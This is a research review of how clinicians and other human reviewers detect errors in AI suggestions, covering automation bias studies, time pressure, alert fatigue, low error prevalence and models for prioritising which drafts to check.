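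A comparison with unaided reading avoids this problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 71% without it and 39% with it. Missing a cancer that the AI did not mark is an omission error, and such errors matter for any plan to let reviewers skim the images that an AI calls normal.

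False alarms can also mislead readers, particularly less experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on brain scans. On scans where the AI flagged something that was not an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's output, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

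*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divide among 20 radiology residents in Turkey. The residents read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and about half of the estimates were wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a correct estimate and 45.3% of cases with a wrong one. In cases of cancer, their accuracy was 92% with a correct estimate and 48% with a wrong one. The accuracy of residents in their last two years barely changed, at 90.7% with a correct estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one.

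Experience helped in all three studies that compared groups, but it protected the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment much less than it protected the senior residents. The difference in tasks may explain this. The residents had written findings, and each wrong estimate was at least 33 percentage points away from the correct one, so a resident who understood the findings could see that the estimate conflicted with them. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous mammogram has less evidence to check the suggestion against.

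### Diagnosis with faulty advice

Qazi and colleagues tested whether trained doctors would follow wrong diagnostic advice, in a randomised trial in Pakistan that NEJM AI published in April 2026. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. The researchers gave half the doctors unaltered recommendations and the other half a set with deliberate errors in three of the six.

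*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an AI error in the case of a 55-year-old woman. She had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case. A doctor could have caught the error by considering the symptoms or looking for the test.

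In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers for reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

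These averages cover all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If the whole adjusted difference came from those three, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice may have been larger. As with the mammograms, part of the gap exists because the other group benefited from good advice.

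The doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far longer than most clinicians have for a message or an alert. Lack of time therefore cannot be the only reason reviewers follow wrong suggestions.

The trial shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable to faulty AI advice, but it can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. To measure its effect, the researchers would have had to give the same advice to untrained doctors and compare how many points each group lost. If untrained doctors had lost 30 points, the course would have been valuable, but if they had lost 14, as the trained doctors did, it would have done nothing. Ashoo writes that the training made no difference, but the trial's design can't support that claim.

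The doctors' deference may have little to do with the advice coming from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Auditors in routine work

Outside experiments, it is harder to tell whether reviewers are right. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten licensed therapists who work as auditors at Headway, a US network of mental health providers. They read notes of first appointments and pass or fail each note on 13 items, such as whether it covers suicidal thoughts and past trauma. From August 2025, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 also gave them a recommended verdict on each item, with a short reason. McLeod and colleagues compared 9,711 notes from the four months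 before the change with 2,677 from the two months after it.

The average review time fell by 43 seconds, from 8.77 minutes to 8.06. The average pass rate rose by only about 2%, but the changes for individual auditors ranged from a fall of 35% to a rise of 35%, which a manager who watched only the average would have missed.

The large shifts occurred on items where auditors agreed with the AI more than 90% of the time. The auditors passed fewer treatment plans than before, and more histories of trauma and self-harm. This could be automation bias, or it could be an improvement, since a patient's trauma may come up in several parts of a note and the AI quotes the passage in its reason, where an auditor might otherwise overlook it. McLeod and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no independent verdict on the notes. They also had no comparison group, and the notes may have changed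 between spring and late summer.

### Which errors reviewers miss

The paediatric trial offers the most direct comparison between types of error, because the same clinicians faced both types in the same documents. A clinician who has just seen the child may recognise that an unsupported addition describes something that never happened. A wrongly expanded abbreviation replaces text that belongs in the document, and if the new words fit the sentence, nothing prompts the clinician to check the original.

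Such substitutions make up a good part of AI errors. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, found hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 AI responses. In 14 of the 50, the model had misidentified a drug or misread an acronym. It once read "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition". That mistake is bizarre enough to stand out, but a clinician may miss a drug name swapped for a similar one.

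Some additions are just as plausible. When a patient in the scribe census said the pain had started yesterday, one product wrote "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026". Two products invented physical examinations for telephone consultations. Fox and colleagues expect reviewers to overlook inventions like the date because they look like careful work, though their study did not test this. The false examination should be easier to catch, at least for a doctor who reads that part of the note and remembers that the consultation was by telephone.

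The draft reply about the child with ketoacidosis gave ordinary advice about stomach viruses, and only five of the 20 doctors flagged what it left out. To notice the omission, a doctor had to diagnose the child from the parent's message, without help from the draft.

Omissions may also be the most common kind of error in AI notes. They make up between 54% and 86% of errors in the human audits that Fox and colleagues compare with their own census. In the census, they make up only 23%, partly because the strict models it used rejected most candidate errors that depended on judging what belonged in the note. AI reviewers also have trouble detecting omissions. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), language models could usually tell notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but did little better than chance when content was missing.

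The argument that clinicians miss omissions more often than other errors is stronger than the evidence for it. A quarter of the doctors flagged the ketoacidosis, but no more than 35% caught any one of the other three errors, including a mistyped drug name in plain view. Reviewers can miss a visible error if they aren't checking the line it's on.

Sánchez suggests that, for diagnoses, the effort of checking matters most. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. This would explain why doctors struggle to reject diagnostic advice that is fluent but wrong, though nobody has tested it directly.

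### Why the rates differ so much

| Reviewers and task | Wrong suggestions | Result when suggestions were wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care doctors, replies to patients | 4 of 18, planted | About a third of errors corrected | PcMED Project |
| 27 radiologists, mammograms | 12 of 40, planted | 20% to 46% rated correctly, depending on experience | Sánchez |
| 20 radiology residents, written breast cases | About half, planted | 45% (junior) and 89% (senior) managed correctly | Atman and colleagues |
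| 22 doctors, diagnosis of written cases | 3 of 6, planted | Reasoning score of 73% across all six cases | Bihorac |
| Emergency clinicians, discharge documents | 44 errors in 58 drafts, none planted | 24 of 44 errors corrected | Yesil |

The percentages in the table are not all detection rates, so they can't be used to rank the five groups of reviewers. Biro and colleagues checked whether the error was still in the message that the doctor sent. The mammogram experiment measured whether the radiologist chose the right category, and a radiologist who rejects the AI's wrong category may still pick another wrong one. The reasoning score in Pakistan included partial credit and also covered the three cases with sound advice.

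Errors planted in simulations also differ from ordinary ones. Researchers tend to choose serious, believable mistakes, which are harder to catch than average, so reviewers look worse than they would in practice. But researchers also plant a lot of errors, and a participant who has spotted two in six cases has good reason to distrust the rest, which makes reviewers look better. It therefore isn't clear which way a given simulation is biased.

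The setting also affects how many errors clinicians catch. A participant reading an invented case has never met the patient, cannot call anyone and knows that a mistake will hurt nobody. A doctor at work knows more about the patient and faces real consequences for a mistake, but is also interrupted and has other patients waiting. Fox and colleagues propose giving their 565 notes to clinicians at a realistic reading speed and counting how many of the known errors they catch. This would provide the catch rate missing from their census, though still without real patients.

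Until someone measures detection in ordinary work, a hospital can only estimate how many AI errors its clinicians miss. If 3.4% of AI suggestions contain a hallucination, as in the African study, 1,000 suggestions would include 34. Reviewers who performed like the paediatric emergency clinicians would miss about 15 of these, and reviewers who performed like the junior clinicians would miss about 29. Both estimates assume that reviewers stay as alert when one suggestion in 29 is wrong as they were in the original studies. Biro and colleagues suspected that the doctors in their experiment became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, even though more than one in five was faulty.

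## How do time pressure, workload and rare errors change what reviewers catch?

Clinicians at work usually have less time than the doctors in the Pakistani diagnosis trial, and encounter fewer errors. Deadlines seem to make people rely on AI more, but there is little evidence that they miss more of its errors as a result. Studies of workload report some striking figures, though the best-known one is easy to misread. For rare errors, the most relevant evidence comes from studies of people searching images and luggage, not of clinicians checking AI.

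### A ten-second countdown

Before some genetic tests on a tumour, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are cancer cells. If the true share is too low, the test can miss a mutation. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 experts, nearly all of them pathologists, estimate this percentage on 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then saw the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system whose estimates were very accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the others.

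In 38 of 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing wrong advice. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. The countdown did not change the rate, which was 19 in 280 estimates both with and without it.

The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and automation bias was impossible, so the experts followed a larger share of the wrong suggestions. With only 19 cases of automation bias in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points, so the countdown could have raised the rate by half without the researchers detecting it.

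On the 25% line that matters for the test, the AI did slightly more harm than good, since only 29 wrong answers became right with its help. Yet it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. Without the countdown, the experts' mean error was 13.6 percentage points alone and 11.7 with AI. With the countdown, it was 15.3 alone and 12.2 with AI.

Reliance on the AI did rise under the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues measured it as

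**reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)**

where "own" is the expert's unaided estimate and "final" is the one made with the AI's estimate in view. The score is 0 for an expert who keeps the original estimate and 1 for an expert who adopts the AI's. Someone who said 20% alone, sees 40% from the AI and answers 30% scores 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

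Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reanalysed the same data without the cases in which all three estimates were identical, and got 0.48 and 0.54. They also fitted a statistical model of the final answer, in which the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

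Neither analysis fully isolates the AI's influence, because the experts never did a second round without it. A pathologist who sees the same image two weeks later may give a different answer even without the AI. The formula counts any change as reliance, even a change away from the AI's estimate, so an expert who goes from 20% to 10% when the AI says 40% still scores 0.25. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which could raise the score by itself. Some of the 38 overturned answers may also be experts changing their minds about a borderline image.

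In those 38 cases, the mean error was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it, and reliance was 0.58 without it and 0.65 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. That is plausible, but the errors varied widely and there were only 19 cases in each condition, so the eight-point gap could well be due to chance.

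The countdown also differs from ordinary time pressure because it gives the pathologist ten seconds for every image, however easy or hard, and time saved on one image can't be used on another. A pathologist with a full tray and an hour left can spend two seconds on an easy slide and a minute on a difficult one, and accepting a suggestion unchecked frees time for the next case. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that real deadlines come from the number of samples. A full worklist could tempt reviewers to accept more suggestions than these experts did, or it could do less damage because reviewers can save their time for the cases that need it.

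### Why hurried people sometimes rely on AI less

Earlier research disagreed about how time pressure affects reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (Rice, Hughes and others, 2008) for the finding that people depend on automation more when time is short, and Rieger and Manzey (2022) for the finding that they depend on it less. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the effect varies with the task or context, which leaves open which features of the task matter.

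Whether time pressure helps or harms people using an automated aid may depend partly on how reliable the aid is. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people search for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports no such benefit with a moderately reliable aid. Under high time pressure, people answered faster but detected less.

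The effort of using the aid may matter too. Accepting an AI answer that is already on the screen is quicker than checking it, but if the user has to open another window or read an explanation, ignoring the aid is quicker. If hurried people take the quicker option, time pressure will make them rely more on answers already on the screen and less on aids that take extra steps to use.

Some of the disagreement may also come from how researchers measure reliance. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 members of the public decide whether two photos showed the same person. The photos disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and could change their own. They switched in 17.7% of trials at two seconds and 14.8% at ten. But their first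 answers were also worse at two seconds, so they disagreed more often with the system, which was usually right. That alone may explain why they switched more often.

Hua and colleagues expected hurried participants to accept more of the system's mistakes. When the system was wrong, its advice cut the share of correct answers by 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. The difference between speeds was not statistically significant, but the system made only two mistakes at each speed, too few for a proper test.

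When the AI is good, a hurried reviewer who follows it more often may make fewer mistakes overall while catching fewer of the AI's. Hua's participants were right 65% of the time alone and 79% with the system, and the gain was largest at two seconds. A hospital that measures only overall accuracy could see a similar gain without noticing that its reviewers had almost stopped catching the AI's mistakes.

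### Interruptions and long shifts

A busy clinician is short of time, but also has more to keep in mind and more interruptions. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested these burdens separately from time pressure. They had 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study prescribe drugs for nine invented patients. Every list of drugs contained one that would harm the patient. For three patients the software flagged the harmful drug, for three it missed the harmful drug and flagged a safe one, and for three it gave no alerts.

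| Alerts | Harmful drug missed | Safe drug wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

The students did much worse with wrong alerts than with none. Lyell and colleagues had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check in the software's built-in drug reference. The false alarm may have made the omission errors worse, because it drew attention to the wrong drug in the same list. The experiment can't separate the effect of the false alarm from that of the missing alert, since the software always made both mistakes together.

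Extra load made no measurable difference to how often the students missed the harmful drug. Complex cases had eight drugs and 17 pieces of information instead of three drugs and six pieces, and in interrupted cases the students had to stop and calculate a dose. With wrong alerts, they missed the harmful drug in 79% of the simple cases, 79% of the interrupted ones and 75% of the complex ones. This counts against the idea that automation bias is mainly a symptom of overload, since students often failed to check even when they had one simple case and a reference book one click away. But a single interruption per patient is mild by hospital standards, and the students were not at the end of a long day.

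*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a four-week study of 1,138 patients in a large emergency department. Doctors in one unit could consult SHAKED, a system built from several language models, while a parallel unit worked without it. Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study period. Within shifts, each additional hour was associated with 28% lower odds that a doctor would open it. At that rate, doctors who used it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

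Poor advice doesn't seem to explain the decline, since expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue and the effort of using another piece of software. Use may also have fallen over the four weeks because the novelty wore off, and later in a shift because the work was different. Doctors were still more likely to use the system for radiology consultations, with about three times the odds.

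The emergency department study measured how often doctors used the AI, but not how many of its errors they caught. It does show that tired doctors leave a tool closed when they have to open it themselves, so they lose its help but aren't misled by its mistakes. A draft note or pre-filled report is already in the record, so signing it takes the least effort. If fatigue pushes clinicians towards the least effort, a tired doctor who ignores an optional tool may also sign a draft without reading it. This is a guess, because no doctor in the study had to make that choice.

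People can also keep up a repetitive checking task for longer than many rules assume. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, airport security screeners checked simulated X-rays of cabin baggage for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after 20 minutes and the other had no breaks. Detection did not decline in either group, though the breaks made the work less distressing. The task lasted only an hour and used simulated baggage, so the result may not apply to clinicians nine hours into a hospital shift.

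### Six times as many alerts

When a hospital's new record system showed six times as many drug warnings, doctors' acceptance of the most severe ones fell from 100% to 8.4% (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018, *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*). The software company TinyFish cites these figures as an example of how volume can overwhelm reviewers, but the original paper's account is more complicated.

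In 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its home-made record system with a commercial one. In outpatient clinics, drug-interaction warnings that interrupted the doctor rose from about two per 100 orders to about 11. Doctors had accepted 100% of the most severe warnings under the old system because it refused to let them order the two drugs together. The new system let them click past these warnings, and acceptance fell to 8.4%. Because the software had stopped blocking these orders, the fall is little evidence of a change in doctors' attention.

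Medium-severity warnings make a fairer comparison, because doctors could override them in both systems. Acceptance of these warnings fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. The new system's longer list of trivial interactions doesn't fully explain the drop, because acceptance also fell for the same drug pairs. For the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole, acceptance fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

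But the design of the warnings changed along with their volume. The old system warned doctors as soon as they picked a drug, required a reason for each override and showed minor interactions as a line of text. The new one interrupted doctors for interactions of every severity, showed the warnings only when they were signing the order, and let them dismiss all the warnings with one click.

In March 2016 the hospital hid the least severe warnings, which halved interruptions about drug interactions. Acceptance rose only from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe warnings and from 6.9% to 9.2% for the medium ones, less than would be expected if the number of warnings had been the main problem. However, total warnings fell only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders, because doctors also saw other kinds, such as those about allergies and doses. Wright and colleagues add that doctors who have stopped trusting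 a system may not start again when it shows fewer warnings.

Even so, they think the way the new system presented its warnings did more harm than the number of warnings. An earlier change at the same hospital supports this view. When the old system began to treat severe, medium and mild interactions differently, acceptance of warnings about medium ones rose from 10% to 29%. This is fairly good news for a hospital planning the review of AI suggestions, because redesigning a screen is easier than reducing the number of patients.

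Overriding a warning isn't necessarily an error, either. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at another teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings about very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. If the reviewed overrides were typical, about 97% of all overrides were right, but about 1,100 were mistakes. Half of the warnings concerned a single combination of blood thinners.

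TinyFish also mentions a study of 112 primary care clinicians in which each additional alert in an encounter was associated with 30% lower odds of acceptance. This fits with alert fatigue, in which people who see frequent warnings stop reading them. But patients who set off many alerts also tend to have complicated treatment, so their clinicians may have good reasons to override the alerts.

### When errors are rare

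Reviewers drift towards the answer that is usually right and miss the exceptions. Doctors who click past drug warnings have learned that the warnings are usually wrong, so they miss the occasional correct one. Someone who checks a good AI's drafts gets used to them being right and misses the occasional error.

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues described the *low-prevalence effect* in visual search experiments, where people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. A person who has looked at dozens of images without finding anything may stop searching sooner, or may want stronger evidence before reporting a target. The second happened in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, where airport screeners changed how much evidence they needed to call a bag suspicious when researchers varied how many bags contained a prohibited item.

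A standard model from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, shows how much a shift in threshold can matter. Suppose that every draft gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is, and that the reviewer queries any draft above a certain threshold. Suspicion varies from draft to draft, but is higher on average for drafts with an error, by *d* standard deviations. The threshold that minimises the total cost of mistakes, measured from the average sound draft, is

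**threshold = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × cost of a false query / cost of a missed error ]**

where p is the share of drafts with an error. The table gives the results for d = 2 and a reviewer who treats a false query as being just as bad as a missed error.

| Drafts with an error | Share of errors caught | Missed errors per 1,000 drafts | Sound drafts queried per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
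| 50% | 84% | 79 | 79 |
| 20% | 62% | 76 | 36 |
| 2% | 17% | 17 | 2 |

The reviewer is equally skilled and attentive in all three rows. Only the threshold changes, because when errors are rare, most drafts that look slightly odd are fine. When the AI's error rate falls from 50% to 20%, the number of missed errors hardly changes. When it falls from 20% to 2%, the AI makes a tenth as many errors, but the number missed falls by a factor of less than five.

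This threshold makes sense only if a missed error and a false query are equally bad. If a missed error is 49 times as bad, the best threshold at a 2% error rate is the same as in the top row. The reviewer then catches about 17 of the 20 errors in 1,000 drafts, but also queries about 156 sound drafts, or about nine for every error found. That is a lot of extra checking when time is limited. A busy clinician may well set the threshold higher, whatever the harm to the patient, because false queries take up the clinician's own time and missed errors usually don't.

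The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The percentages depend on the model's assumption that suspicion varies as much among sound drafts as among faulty ones, but a version with unequal variation fits the baggage data better. People may also adjust their threshold less than the formula implies they should.

Detection rates from experiments may therefore not carry over to a more accurate clinical AI. In the tests on draft replies and written breast cases, more than a fifth of the suggestions were wrong. If a product errs in 2% of its drafts, reviewers could catch a much smaller share of the errors than those participants did. They would still miss fewer errors in total, as in the table, so the more accurate AI remains the better choice. But a hospital that expects its reviewers to keep catching, say, half of the errors as the AI improves would underestimate how many of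 the remaining errors get past them.

The direct test of whether reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare would be to give clinicians the same AI errors in two queues, one with many errors and one with few. None of the experiments on pathologists, prescribing students or face matching did this. Rosbach and colleagues used a single AI system throughout, Lyell and colleagues gave every student wrong alerts for three patients in nine, and Hua and colleagues fixed the system's error rate at 7.7% and told participants how accurate it was. Rice, Keller and colleagues varied the reliability of their drone aid, but they report its effect on overall performance, not the share of the aid's errors that people caught.

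Such a test would take a lot of clinicians' time. To observe 100 errors, researchers need clinicians to review 500 suggestions if the error rate is 20%, but 5,000 if it is 2%. At a minute each, 5,000 suggestions take 83 hours. Adding seeded errors to the queue would shorten the work, but it would also make errors less rare, which would change the condition the researchers wanted to study.

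## Which AI suggestions should be reviewed first?

In the example of the 60 drafts, every draft was equally likely to contain an error, so the doctor could do no better than pick at random. With an accurate risk score, the doctor can spend the same hour on the drafts most likely to be wrong and find many more errors. If the score is bad, the doctor may find fewer errors than by treating all drafts alike. Even when the score is accurate, the draft most likely to be wrong isn't always the one most worth checking, because some errors are more harmful than others, or harder to find or correct.

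### Dividing an hour between high-risk and low-risk drafts

Suppose the 60 drafts again contain six errors on average, but 20 of the drafts each have a 24% chance of containing an error and the other 40 each have a 3% chance. The high-risk drafts then contain 4.8 errors on average and the low-risk drafts 1.2. There is no set-up time, and detection follows the exponential curve with κ = 2 minutes, as before.

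Koopman's search theory includes a rule for dividing the time. If a draft has a probability p of containing an error and the doctor has already allotted t minutes to it, further time on that draft finds errors at a rate of

**errors found per extra minute = (p/κ) × exp(−t/κ)**

The exponential term is the chance that the doctor would still have missed an error after t minutes. If two drafts had different rates, the doctor could find more errors by moving a few seconds to the one with the higher rate. In the best plan, the risk multiplied by this chance is therefore the same for every draft that gets any time, and no higher for the drafts that get none. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes the same idea as gradually lowering the rate of return that a place must offer before it gets any effort.

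The product starts at 0.24 for a high-risk draft and 0.03 for a low-risk one. After three minutes on each high-risk draft, it is 0.054, still above 0.03. The doctor should therefore spend all 60 minutes on the 20 high-risk drafts. This finds 3.73 errors on average, compared with 2.36 from spending one minute on every draft.

The doctor should start on the low-risk drafts only after spending 2 × ln 8, or about 4.2, minutes on each high-risk draft, which takes about 83 minutes in total. The doctor should then divide any remaining time equally among all 60 drafts. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) proves a similar result for a search over a continuous area.

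| Review budget | Time per high-risk draft | Time per low-risk draft | Errors found | Errors found if time is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 1.5 min | 0 | 2.53 | 1.33 |
| 60 min | 3.0 min | 0 | 3.73 | 2.36 |
| 120 min | 4.8 min | 0.6 min | 4.68 | 3.79 |
| 240 min | 6.8 min | 2.6 min | 5.51 | 5.19 |

Prioritising helps most when time is short. With half an hour, the doctor finds nearly twice as many errors by prioritising as by spreading the time evenly, but with four hours, the doctor finds only 6% more.

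Set-up time makes low-risk drafts even less worth opening. If each draft takes 45 seconds to open, the doctor finds 3.24 errors in an hour by checking the 20 high-risk drafts, compared with 1.41 under the best plan without a risk score. The doctor then spends no time on low-risk drafts unless at least about 128 minutes are available.

The best plan for the hour still leaves an average of 2.27 errors, 1.2 of them in drafts that nobody has opened. If a hospital sends those drafts anyway, it accepts that some patients get no protection from review. That choice may be hard to defend to a patient harmed by an unreviewed draft, even if the plan prevents more harm overall.

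### If the risk score is wrong

If a score predicts errors no better than chance, a doctor who spends the hour on the 20 drafts it flags finds 1.55 errors, a third fewer than by spreading the time evenly across all the drafts. The two approaches find the same number of errors when the flagged third of the drafts contains just over half of all errors.

*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) distinguishes the chance of success a searcher expects from the true chance. The optimal plan maximises the chance the searcher expects, because it uses the searcher's own estimate of where the target is. A doctor with an inaccurate risk score can follow Koopman's rule exactly and expect to find 3.73 errors, but find fewer than half that many.

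A doctor who isn't sure of the score can spend two minutes on each flagged draft and 30 seconds on each of the others.

| Plan for 60 minutes | Errors found if the score is right | Errors found if the score is useless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min on every draft | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| 3 min on each flagged draft only | 3.73 | 1.55 |
| 2 min on each flagged draft, 30 s on the others | 3.30 | 2.15 |

The mixed plan finds about a tenth fewer errors if the score is good, and almost 40% more if it is useless. Looking briefly at unflagged drafts also gives the doctor a chance to notice that the score is failing. But if each draft takes 45 seconds to set up, opening all 40 unflagged drafts would take half an hour, so it would be better to check a random few properly.

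### Why the likeliest error may not be the best one to look for

Koopman's rule ranks the 60 drafts by risk alone because they are alike in every other way. Real AI suggestions differ in how long their errors take to find. Suppose a long discharge summary has a 24% chance of containing an error that takes ten minutes to find on average, and a short reply has a 6% chance of containing one that takes a minute. When a reviewer starts checking, they find errors at a rate of 0.024 per minute in the summary and 0.06 per minute in the reply. The reply should therefore be reviewed first, even though it is only a quarter as likely to contain an error.

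Some errors also do more harm than others. If an error in a draft with a 3% chance of error would do eight times as much harm as one in a draft with a 24% chance, the two drafts deserve equal review time. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) argue for extra checks where an error would have the worst clinical consequences. They also suggest having cheap AI models screen everything and stronger models re-examine the doubtful cases before any reach a clinician, because too many false alarms would overload the reviewers. Their paper is a proposal without data, written partly by staff of the company healthPrecision.

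Finally, a reviewer may find an error and be unable to correct it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, combine these considerations in a single score:

**review value = risk × ease of correction × severity / cost of review**

Ease of correction is itself the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is high if the available evidence shows what needs to change, and the second is high if there is only one clear way to change it. When a sentence misstates a number from a table, both are 1 because the reviewer can copy the right number from the table.

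Park and colleagues tested the score on 720 answers to questions about company accounts and scientific claims. They had planted errors of five kinds in half of the answers. A program ranked the answers either by risk alone or by review value, and the review budget covered the top 20% (144 answers).

Ranking by risk and ranking by review value left almost the same share of the wrong answers unreviewed, 60.5% and 60.0%. The lowest possible share was 60.0%, since 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of 360 wrong answers. But using the evidence, a reviewer could correct only about 43 of the errors selected by risk, compared with about 102 of those selected by review value. After correction, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained with ranking by risk and 71.6% with ranking by review value.

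Despite this improvement, the review-value ranking left a larger severity-weighted share of errors unreviewed, at 0.668 compared with 0.549. The table shows which errors this ranking left unreviewed more often.

| Planted error | Ease of correction | Severity | Ease × severity | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50% |
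| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 62.5% |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |

An answer that overstates its scope, for example by applying a finding to more cases than the evidence covers, scores at most 0.18, even if it's certain to be wrong. An answer with a 20% risk of containing a wrong number scores higher. Overstated answers therefore never ranked high enough to be reviewed, although the researchers had rated overstatement as twice as severe as a wrong number.

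The benchmark is weak evidence for clinical work. It contains no medical records or human reviewers, and half of its answers are wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Park and colleagues chose the values for ease and severity themselves. When they raised both components of ease by 0.2, ranking by review value no longer did better than ranking by risk (0.888 compared with 0.881). When 5% of answers were wrong, which is closer to clinical use, ranking by review value still did better after correction (0.551 compared with 0.632).

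A hospital would also need to define a successful correction differently. Park and colleagues gave credit only when fixed rules could produce the right answer from the evidence, and none for holding back a wrong one. But a doctor who realises that a draft reply has missed a child's ketoacidosis can stop the message and phone the parent at once, both of which are more urgent than rewriting the draft. In the clinic, it would make more sense to multiply risk by the harm that the reviewer can still prevent, whether or not the text is easy to fix.

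### A triage protocol from West China Hospital

All of these plans depend on a risk score, and an AI model's own confidence is often a poor score. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative, a protocol developed at West China Hospital in Chengdu. The AI doctor in the study is a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, that a hospital can run on its own computers. It questions a simulated patient, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. The protocol then either accepts the diagnosis automatically or sends the case to a clinician.

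First, the system hides the proposed diagnosis and the reasoning behind it, leaving only the evidence: the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scans. Qiu and colleagues do this so that a plausible but wrong explanation cannot influence the score.

The same model then rates whether this evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis, on a five-level scale from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The system reads the probability the model assigns to each level instead of having it write an answer, and corrects these probabilities for any preference the model shows when given no evidence. The levels count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the score is their average, weighted by the corrected probabilities. If these were 10% for the middle level, 30% for the fourth and 60% for the top one, the score would be 0.875.

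Next, the hospital sets a threshold using past cases with known diagnoses. In the main analysis, Qiu and colleagues set it so that half of these cases scored high enough to be accepted, and left it unchanged for new patients. They chose the share in advance because, when they instead searched the past cases for the threshold that would accept the most diagnoses, the accepted diagnoses fell short of the accuracy target more often in new cases.

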